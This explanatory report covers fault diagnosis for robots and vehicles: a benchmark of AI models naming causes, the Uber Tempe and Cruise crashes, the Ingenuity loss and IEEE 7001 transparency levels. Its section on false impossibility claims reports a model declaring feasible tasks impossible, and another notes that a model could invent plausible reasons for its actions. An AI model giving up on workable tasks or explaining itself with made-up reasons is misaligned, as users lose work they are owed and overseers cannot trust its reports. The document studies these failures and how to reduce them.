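Opus misinterpreted the robot's speed on the long straight. It assumed that a robot without the cap would exceed its rated speed there, and the robot did not. But a later line of the software, which Opus could not read and did not allow for, also limits the speed, so the peak would have been 0.6 m/s with or without the cap. Opus answered with 50% confidence that the low gain was the only fault.

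It had not needed to buy anything, because only the true pair, of the twelve causes on the list, fits the outcome of the first mission. The robot took 22 seconds to finish that mission, and with the low gain alone it would have taken 20. But the 22-second time helps only someone who knows what time each cause would have produced.

### Choosing the next measurement

Expected information gain is a way of comparing measurements before paying for them. It is the average amount by which a measurement should reduce the uncertainty about the cause:

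expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result

De Kleer and Williams used the same idea to choose where to measure a circuit. Engineers usually measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds, so four equally likely causes amount to two bits.

Suppose a delivery robot keeps missing its waypoints, and the four equally likely causes are weak steering, weak steering with a missing speed cap, undersized wheels, and late position data. (The causes, results and prices in this example are invented.)

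| Test | How it divides the causes | Expected gain | Price | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on a straight | All four give the same result | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
| Distance covered on a straight | Wheels / the other three | 0.81 bits | 1 | 0.81 |
| Width of a sharp turn | Steering / steering and cap / the other two | 1.5 bits | 3 | 0.5 |

The distance test has a one-in-four chance of showing that the wheels are to blame, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise three causes remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

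The turn test gives the engineer more information, but the distance test gives more information per unit. Measuring the distance first, and the turn only if the wheels are sound, takes 3.25 units on average, compared with 3.5 when starting with the turn. Choosing the test with the most information per unit at each step works here, although it can miss a combination of tests that takes fewer units.

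All of this depends on the middle column being correct. An engineer who wrongly believes that a missing cap raises the peak speed will expect the first test to be useful, run it, and then rule out the true cause.

### What the models were missing

Dan's main results cover 94 tasks, 44 with one fault and 50 with two. A reference program solved all 94. It had the simulator's result for every cause and chose measurements by expected gain per unit of price. Opus, choosing its own measurements, solved 32 of the single-fault tasks but named both faults in only 10 of the two-fault tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 34 of the single-fault tasks and 2 of the two-fault tasks.

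Poor choice of measurements explains little of this. In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers, the measurements it had taken were enough to identify the cause. A program that took measurements at random and could predict the results each cause would produce solved 47 of the two-fault tasks, but only 22 of the single-fault tasks, where the choice of measurements mattered more.

Dan then gave four models the same measurements. Where the available tests could tell the causes apart, the measurements were chosen so that only the true cause fitted all of them. In a second version, each model also got the simulator's result for every cause on the list.

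| Model | Correct from measurements alone (of 94) | Correct with every cause's simulated result (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 89 |

The right-hand column is not evidence of skill in diagnosis, because a program that only compares strings of text also scores 94. It does show that the models could match a result to a prediction, so their difficulty was in producing the predictions. The ones they wrote themselves were rarely right, and Opus solved 40 tasks with its own predictions, compared with 38 without them.

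The two-fault scores probably understate the models' ability. The instructions didn't mention that a cause could consist of two faults, and a correct answer had to include a fault that did no harm by itself. In 16 of the 50 two-fault tasks, Opus named one of the two faults and nothing else. But in 14 it named neither, which a preference for simple answers doesn't explain.

When Opus could use the simulator to see what any cause would produce, it solved every task. An engineer can do the same by creating the suspected fault on purpose, in a simulator or on a spare robot, and recording what happens. For the worn gripper in the earlier example, the engineer would lower the force on a healthy gripper and compare its log with the one from the drop. This is slower than reasoning about what should happen, but it would have exposed the mistake about the speed cap immediately.

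### A repair that works can leave a fault behind

Engineers often treat a successful repair as proof that they found the cause. Dan tested this by giving the models the code and letting them fix it. A repair passed if the robot then drove correctly in hidden missions and met some further checks.

Opus passed 49 of the 50 two-fault tasks, but only 17 of those 49 repairs removed both faults. In the delivery example above, it restored the heading gain but not the speed cap, and the robot then completed every mission. If someone later lowered the gain to make the ride smoother, the robot would start swinging off its route, and the engineer would probably blame the new setting alone.

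Of the 32 faults that remained, 18 were not oversights, because they were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give. Where the documentation described the correct form, Opus removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs. The instructions also asked for minimal fixes. Without that request, Opus removed both faults in 24 of 50 successful repairs, though in all the additional repairs that did so, it changed one setting to a value that was still not the original.

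Dan could count the remaining faults only because the researcher had planted them. After a real failure, nobody has a complete list of what was wrong, so passing the test that used to fail shows only that the repair was sufficient under the tested conditions. To look for a second fault, an engineer can put the first one back in simulation and check whether it reproduces the whole failure. With only the low gain restored, 6 missions fail instead of the original 16, so something else must have contributed.

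### Where the list of suspects comes from

Opus at least had a list of possible causes that included the right one. Real investigators have to write their own list, and earlier failures of similar robots are a good place to start.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automate this for collections too large to read. One model proposes a cause for each failure from selected images from around it. Another sorts the proposed causes into types, counts them, and sets aside any that fit none. For recorded kitchen tasks, a language model compared the proposed causes with an expert's and rated them as agreeing in 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones.

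Sorting can't correct a wrong explanation. If the first model regularly mistakes oily parts for weak grips, sorting will produce a large and convincing group called "weak grip". The groups help an engineer decide what to put on the list and which recordings to examine, but the engineer should still test a few cases from each group before changing anything.

### When failure looks like impossibility

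The list can also shrink too early. In the earlier drawer example, a missed handle was mistaken for a "blocked" drawer. Sun and colleagues found this kind of conclusion in an average of 21 of 60 tasks per run of their experiment. It was false in an average of 19.5 of those tasks, meaning that some version of the system could do the task at least 80% of the time.

A single failed program is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose 5% of tasks are impossible, and first attempts fail on 60% of the rest. After one failure, the chance that the task is impossible rises only to 8%. Five independent failures would raise it to 40%. Five attempts that all miss the same handle are not independent, though, so together they provide little more evidence than one failure.

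Sun and colleagues' model, Qwen3.8-27B, tended to repeat attempts in this way. On seven tasks that it always failed, the researchers rewrote or removed its claims that the task was impossible and required three different strategies. It still tried small variations of its first approach and succeeded in only 9 of 350 attempts. When it was given strategies from Claude Opus 5.5 instead, it succeeded in 342, which suggests that it could carry out a good plan but had trouble abandoning its own explanation.

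A log of what each action achieved let the model consider other explanations. In one task, the robot put a red bottle in a basket and the attempt failed. The model first attributed the failure to a physical limit on how the robot could place objects. The new log showed that the robot had released the bottle over the basket and that the basket had not moved. The model then rechecked the instruction and found that the robot had picked the wrong object. The success rate on that task rose from 0% to 98%.

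The researchers also tested the log separately from their tighter rule for reusing lessons. The rule alone reduced the number of tasks with false claims only to 16. Adding the results of each action lowered it to 11, and adding each object's final position lowered it to 8.5, so most of the improvement came from better evidence.

Even with the full log, the model declared 10.5 tasks impossible on average, and 8.5 of those claims (81%) were false, compared with 93% before. The log made such claims less frequent but not much more reliable. An operator who reads that a robot "cannot" do something should ask what evidence would distinguish an impossible task from one the robot did badly. These results come from one model in simulation, and a real drawer is more likely to be stuck than a simulated one.

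### Tempe, where the data were plentiful

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat of the car, a modified Volvo, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's final report draws on Uber's log, Volvo's own recorders, cameras facing the road and the operator, the operator's phone records, and inspections of the car and the site. The investigators checked that Uber's log and Volvo's recorders, which overlapped, agreed on how the car had moved. They also timed events relative to the impact. The operator's seat belt had tightened 1.7 seconds after the impact, too late for the first blow to have triggered it, so they attributed the tightening to the car's second contact with the pedestrian.

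According to the log, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failure. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that the sensors had missed her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software interpreted the sensor data after that first detection.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
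| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

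Every time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and started predicting her path again. It tracked her all the way across the road without identifying that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Once the software recognised the danger, it held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The timeline suggests that this delay did not cause the collision. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds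 before it. Removing the delay could have reduced the speed at which the car hit the pedestrian, but would not have let the system stop in time.

The investigators also considered whether an attentive person could have avoided the crash. When they visited the site at the same time of night, they could see much further than the video from the road-facing camera implied. The pedestrian appears in that video only about two seconds before the impact, which on its own suggests that nobody could have avoided the crash. The other camera showed the operator looking down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

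Two companies then tested what might have prevented the crash. One was Uber, which replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result supports the diagnosis, but the new version included many changes besides keeping an object's earlier positions, so the replay doesn't show which change made the difference. Running the old software with only the stored positions added would have been a better test of the cause.

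Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and both companies had an interest in the results.

The NTSB found several contributing causes, including the software's limits, the missing emergency braking, the operator's distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its operators. An investigator who stopped at the first sufficient explanation would have left most of these causes in place, as in Dan's two-fault tasks.

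### Ingenuity, where they were not

On 18 January 2024, NASA lost contact with Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, at the end of its 72nd flight. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) summarises the limited flight data. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and communications had stopped. NASA regained contact the next day and received pictures of the broken rotor blades six days after the flight.

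Nobody could inspect the wreck, so the engineers had to work out what each possible cause would look like in the photographs. They first suspected that the helicopter had landed at an angle and its blades had hit the ground. But all four blades had snapped about a third of the way from the tip. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said this suggested that similar loads had broken all of them at the same weak point, and a structural analysis of the blades supported this. Blades that struck sand one after another would more likely have broken in different places.

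The previous flight, Flight 71, also provided evidence. Ingenuity had trouble navigating over the same kind of smooth sand and landed moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for. It bounced and ploughed through the sand. The photographs from Flight 72 showed similar marks, so the engineers inferred another fast sideways landing. Grip adds in CBS News' *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs* that the slope was probably the steepest Ingenuity had ever landed on. Most likely, the helicopter touched down moving sideways, rotated rapidly to match the slope, and bent its fast-spinning blades until they broke.

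Grip called this the most likely of several possible scenarios. The data can't rule out that a blade broke just before landing, either from fatigue built up over time or from hidden damage from Flight 71. If the damage came from Flight 71, navigation was still at fault, because navigation trouble had caused that landing. If fatigue broke the blade, a future helicopter may need stronger blades as well as better navigation. The engineers recommended improving navigation over smooth ground. They also recommended better handling of flight data when something goes wrong, which might settle such a question next time.

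The Tempe investigators could reject explanations by checking one record against another. The Ingenuity team had too few records to do this, so they relied on a physical pattern, a precedent and calculation. They still rejected their first explanation, which had seemed plausible when the pictures arrived.

### What a control log can settle

Some questions need much less investigation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police the car's self-driving software was on.

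The preliminary account in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged the software, which requires a driver to supervise it. But the car's data also show that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

If the software sped the car up, the log should show its command rising while the pedal stayed where it was. If the driver did it, the pedal reading should rise first. The car would move the same way in both cases, so someone watching the security camera footage could not tell which had happened. A log should therefore store the human's inputs, the software's commands and the car's response separately, each with its own timestamp.

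A faulty pedal sensor could read 100% with nobody's foot on the pedal. An investigator would want a second sensor or an inspection of the pedal before ruling that out. The reading also can't show why the driver pressed the pedal. A deliberate push, a slumped leg and a foot on the wrong pedal could all leave the same reading. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

An earlier crash in Spring, Texas, in April 2021 shows how a re-enactment can add to such a log. Two men died in a burning Tesla, and rescuers found neither of them in the driver's seat, which suggested that the car had driven itself. ABC News' *NTSB: Driver was behind wheel at time of Texas Tesla crash* reports that investigators took another Tesla to the same road and could not get its automatic steering to engage, possibly because the road had no lane markings. A home security camera had filmed the owner getting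 into the driver's seat, and the fire-damaged recorder showed the accelerator pressed as far as 98.8%. The test alone could not prove what the first car had done, since that car might have had different software or settings, but the test, video and recorder data together left little support for the idea that nobody had been driving.

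## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023, step by step

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*. The car's cameras filmed the dragging, and remote staff saw part of it live. But more than six hours passed before anyone said plainly in Cruise's internal messages that the car had dragged her, and a month passed before Cruise included the dragging in a federal crash report.

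Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the first after interviewing 88 Cruise employees and contractors and reviewing more than 205,000 documents to find out who knew what. It did not interview any regulators. The engineering firm Exponent wrote the second, a technical analysis that relied on Cruise's data, and Cruise redacted many passages before publication. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

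### Ten seconds at the crossing

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and its driver later fled. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

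| Seconds | What happened | What the sensors recorded | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crossed the Cruise car's lane | A pedestrian, tracked continuously | She would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | She was about to stop in front of the Nissan | Both the woman and the Nissan | Their paths might meet, but neither would enter the car's path |
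| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | A camera image of the impact | No reason to brake |
| −0.78 | She landed 21.5 feet ahead of the car | Intermittent detections | Still no braking |
| −0.3 to −0.25 | She lay in the lane | Something on the road ahead | A pedestrian, for the last time, then an unknown object to brake for |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | Only her raised leg, on lidar | A side impact |
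| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Anti-lock brakes engaging | No change |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Her feet and lower legs, on the left side camera | Not yet in an acceptable stopping place |
| 1.83 | The car moved off and reached 7.7 mph | Her legs, still on camera | Pull over |
| 5.8 | The car was still dragging her | The left rear wheel turning out of step with the others | Driving ability reduced, so stop |
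| 8.8 | The car came to rest | Her legs, still on camera | No pedestrian identified |

The robotaxi's sensors missed nothing important before the Nissan hit the woman. The robotaxi had tracked her for more than half a minute and had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision. But its software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. Comparing the two predicted paths would have given the robotaxi almost five seconds' warning.

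The car also braked late. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if it had braked as she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later, after travelling more than 14 feet. By then its sensors were detecting her only intermittently, but it did not need to identify her to brake for something in the road.

Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake, and the Nissan had struck her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The argument is sound for a human driver, but Exponent's summary adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car's software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which would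 have left the software more than two seconds to react.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard of comparison. He says Exponent accepts that the car was confident enough to accelerate towards a pedestrian, then excuses the car for reacting no better than a person. He also points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### Why the car moved again

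After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over, based partly on where the impact was. It inferred the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the woman was so low and so close to the car that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only her bent leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact, and chose to pull over.

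The software stopped classifying her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. Exponent ruled this out as a cause, because after a collision the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. The software had lost her position, and classifying her as a pedestrian would not have restored it.

The second error was in the car's map. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

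Some of the car's own data indicated what had happened. The left side camera showed the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The anti-lock brakes also engaged as the front wheel ran over her, although that alone could have had other causes.

The most useful check would have been for the car to stay still until someone had looked, since it had just hit a person and could not establish where that person was. This would not have required better perception. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, and remote staff connected within five seconds. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

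The car stopped because of wheel slip. The woman's body was resisting its movement, and her legs kept the left rear wheel from turning in step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. It never recognised that someone was underneath. An engineer who had only the resulting status code might have looked for a faulty wheel sensor.

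Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that the report elsewhere describes the same response as gradual slowing. The car took another three seconds to stop.

### Six hours inside Cruise

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected while the car was still moving. Cruise interviewed them on 10 and 12 October. One described the woman landing on the bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either, because one declined and the other did not reply. If the interview notes are accurate, the live feed showed evidence of the second movement within seconds.

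The car sent two recorded clips, a 3-second one almost at once and a 14-second one about three minutes after the crash. Both showed the collision but not the dragging. The longer clip could have covered the five seconds before impact and everything up to the final stop. A rule that crash clips must continue until the car has come to rest would have prevented this omission.

At 9:49 p.m. Cruise's incident team graded the crash as minor, apparently because remote staff had described it as a "minor collision". Koopman finds no explanation for that description, given what the staff had seen. By then rescuers had spoken to the remote staff through the car and told them to keep it still. A bystander had called the emergency services, and Koopman finds no sign that Cruise ever did. The incident team raised the grade to the most serious level at 11:31 p.m. The team might have learned of the dragging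 from one phone call to the people who had watched the live feed, but there is no indication that anyone at Cruise spoke to them before the October interviews.

Evidence from the street was also slow to reach Cruise. A contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual internal channel, which he thought was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

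Cruise retrieved the car at 1:30 a.m. and began copying its data. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had processed everything else from the car. An automatic alert when the crash video was ready would have come four hours earlier.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance centre's data that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath, and posted this in the incident channel, which had 77 employees in it. When a colleague asked whether she had been under the car as it moved, the engineer replied, "I believe so". People at Cruise knew the central fact from then on, but some of those who would brief regulators that day still did not.

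### What Cruise told the public and regulators

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's senior staff concentrated on correcting this. They discussed the dragging on the morning of 3 October and decided to leave their public statement unchanged. Well into the afternoon, Cruise was still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", although senior members of the communications team knew by then that this was false.

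A Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could deduce the dragging by comparing footage from just before the impact with social media videos of where the car ended up. *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October after hearing about it from a city politician.

Cruise planned to show officials the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The disclosure therefore depended on a home internet connection and on viewers noticing a detail in one of nine small pictures.

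| Who | First discussion on 3 October | What they learned | When Cruise supplied or showed the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Video call in the morning | An adviser saw the car move again but did not ask about dragging, according to Cruise | During the call, with connection problems |
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Video call at 10:30 a.m. | The playback failed to show the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
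| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Partly remote meeting at 11:30 a.m. | Nobody pointed out the dragging, and the two sides dispute which video Cruise showed | Disputed for the meeting, supplied on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing about the second movement | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Video call at 3:30 p.m. | They saw the car move with the woman underneath and asked about it | During the call, several times |

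The last meeting shows that the data were good enough to reveal the second movement. Once the video played properly, city officials noticed the movement and asked to see it again. A Cruise employee who was also watching for the first time called it "very obvious". In the earlier meetings, Cruise could have disclosed the movement in one sentence, whether or not the video worked.

On the NHTSA call, Cruise's presenter had connection trouble. He paused the video after the impact, took questions and did not resume it. He also said or agreed that the last thing anyone would want was to move a car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably referring to the rescue, but Cruise's lawyers later worried that the regulators might conclude the car had never moved.

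Quinn Emanuel reports that before that call, the presenter had prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car moved. The answer was that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, after which the design allowed the car to pull over. But the car set off 1.83 seconds after the impact, too soon for remote assistance to have prompted the move, and on 16 October Cruise confirmed to the DMV that the car had decided on its own to move.

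The DMV insists that it never saw the dragging on 3 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended at the first stop and that the agency heard about the second movement from another agency. Several of Cruise's attendees recalled playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer confirmed that he had the file and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. It did not show what he had played, which a recording of the meeting would have shown. Quinn Emanuel thinks he probably played the full video and that it froze.

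### Two federal reports without the dragging

NHTSA required companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October and left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the second movement. But the deputy general counsel, who had to approve the report, knew about it. She had called it the "Biggest issue candidly" that morning, according to notes from a preparation meeting.

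The second report, filed about a week later, stated that there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news about the incident either, and Cruise's procedures did not require a lawyer to review a report that the paralegal considered unchanged.

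The instructions for the reports explicitly call for "post-crash details", so it is difficult to accept the argument by some Cruise staff that the reports only had to cover the collision itself. After General Motors pressed for a fuller account, Cruise finally disclosed in its third report, in early November, that the car had pulled the woman forward.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing its first report, and could have caught the report's omission by comparing the draft with that video. NHTSA found the missing details by watching it. The agency later imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer oversight under a consent order.

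### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and Cruise accepted its findings. The firm concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its strongest argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the same day and discussed the dragging with city officials, which would have made little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

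The same report contains evidence less favourable to Cruise. One employee said that a participant in the DMV meeting had called Cruise "kind of lucky they didn't ask", and another recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Both accounts are second-hand, and they do not prove that anyone planned the omission beforehand. But they suggest that some people realised the DMV had missed something important, and nobody went back to correct it.

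More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time of the regulatory and media discussions. Koopman, who is less interested in motive than in the result, argues that failing to volunteer this information did the company more damage than the crash itself. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith goes further about Cruise's dealings with the press in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. He thinks the company was misleading the public intentionally at some point, because it deliberately left a false account uncorrected. He also notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report does not describe. But he considers "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" an unfairly incomplete summary, because it leaves out the driver who hit her first and fled.

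In November 2024, ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the agreement, under which Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and prosecutors deferred the case. The charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA, so it does not establish what Cruise's staff intended in the meetings. The admission is stronger evidence about the written report than Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding, which the firm had called subject to change.

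### Suspension and recall

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the reasons. On 26 October Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the software in all 950 of them.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven just over 5 million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39% if the rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single event cannot rule out the lower one.

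The filing states that updated collision detection software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It does not mention the map error, so other companies could not learn from it that a wrong lane edge had helped to set the car moving. Cruise may have corrected the map separately, or the repair may have left a contributing fault in place, as in Dan's two-fault tasks.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the regulator closed its investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and since gone out of business.

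## What standards and laws require

Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after hitting her, but California law required the car to keep sensor data only from the 30 seconds before a collision. The full video existed because Cruise's system recorded more than the law required. Other rules leave similar gaps. Each sets out what a machine must record, what triggers the recording and who may read it. Anyone who needs data the rule doesn't cover depends on the manufacturer to have kept it and to share it.

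### Grading a robot's transparency

The standard that deals most directly with this problem is IEEE 7001-2021, which is voluntary and comes from the IEEE, an international engineering association. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved in December 2021, published in March 2022 and free to read. It is the final version of P7001, the draft described earlier, and keeps the same five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. A robot gets a separate level from 0 to 5 for each group, because an engineer who repairs a robot needs different information from someone who lives with it.

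Winfield and colleagues give shortened definitions from the draft for two of the groups.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log stores sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs with their dates and times |
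| 3 | The robot can answer "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if ...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for displaying the log |

A robot must meet each of the investigators' levels before it can reach the next. This rule does not apply to the users' levels, so a designer may offer the simulation without the manual.

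An assessor goes through the levels for each group, decides whether the robot demonstrably has each required feature, and records the evidence. A company can also choose its target levels before designing a robot. In one of the paper's examples, a maker of vacuum robots for hospitals aims for level 3 for investigators. Its reason for going no higher is that the robot will have few behaviours and will not learn.

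As an example, the paper assesses RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot, and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces when it wakes that it is a robot. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, investigators and lawyers. The original design had no data recorder, which would have meant level 0 for investigators, but the paper assumes that the designers added one after a risk assessment recommended it. The log would show what the bear's sensors detected and what its motors did. If a child became too attached to the bear, investigators would also want to know why the chatbot had answered as it did, which requires level 4.

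The arm with the slipping gripper stores joint data around a fault but has no camera, so it fails level 1 for investigators and scores 0 on the scale, however good its joint data are. A robot with only a camera scores 1. An investigator might still prefer the arm, because in Pathak and Krishna's tests of dropped objects, force readings identified the cause and pictures mostly did not.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual is enough for that. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance would be misleading without the levels reached. The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of an action, but a robot reaches level 3 for users by having a "why" function. A language model that invents plausible reasons would meet that requirement, so an assessor should also test whether the answers are accurate.

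There is little public evidence that anyone has adopted the standard. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* refers readers to a certification programme that covers transparency, but it names no robot that has been assessed. None of the laws below requires compliance with the standard.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. The two texts are meant to have matching technical requirements but differ in legal effect.

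UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, but it had not by early December. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

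The other text, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties to the agreement voted for it, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. It binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin that process and must tell the forum why if it cannot finish. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

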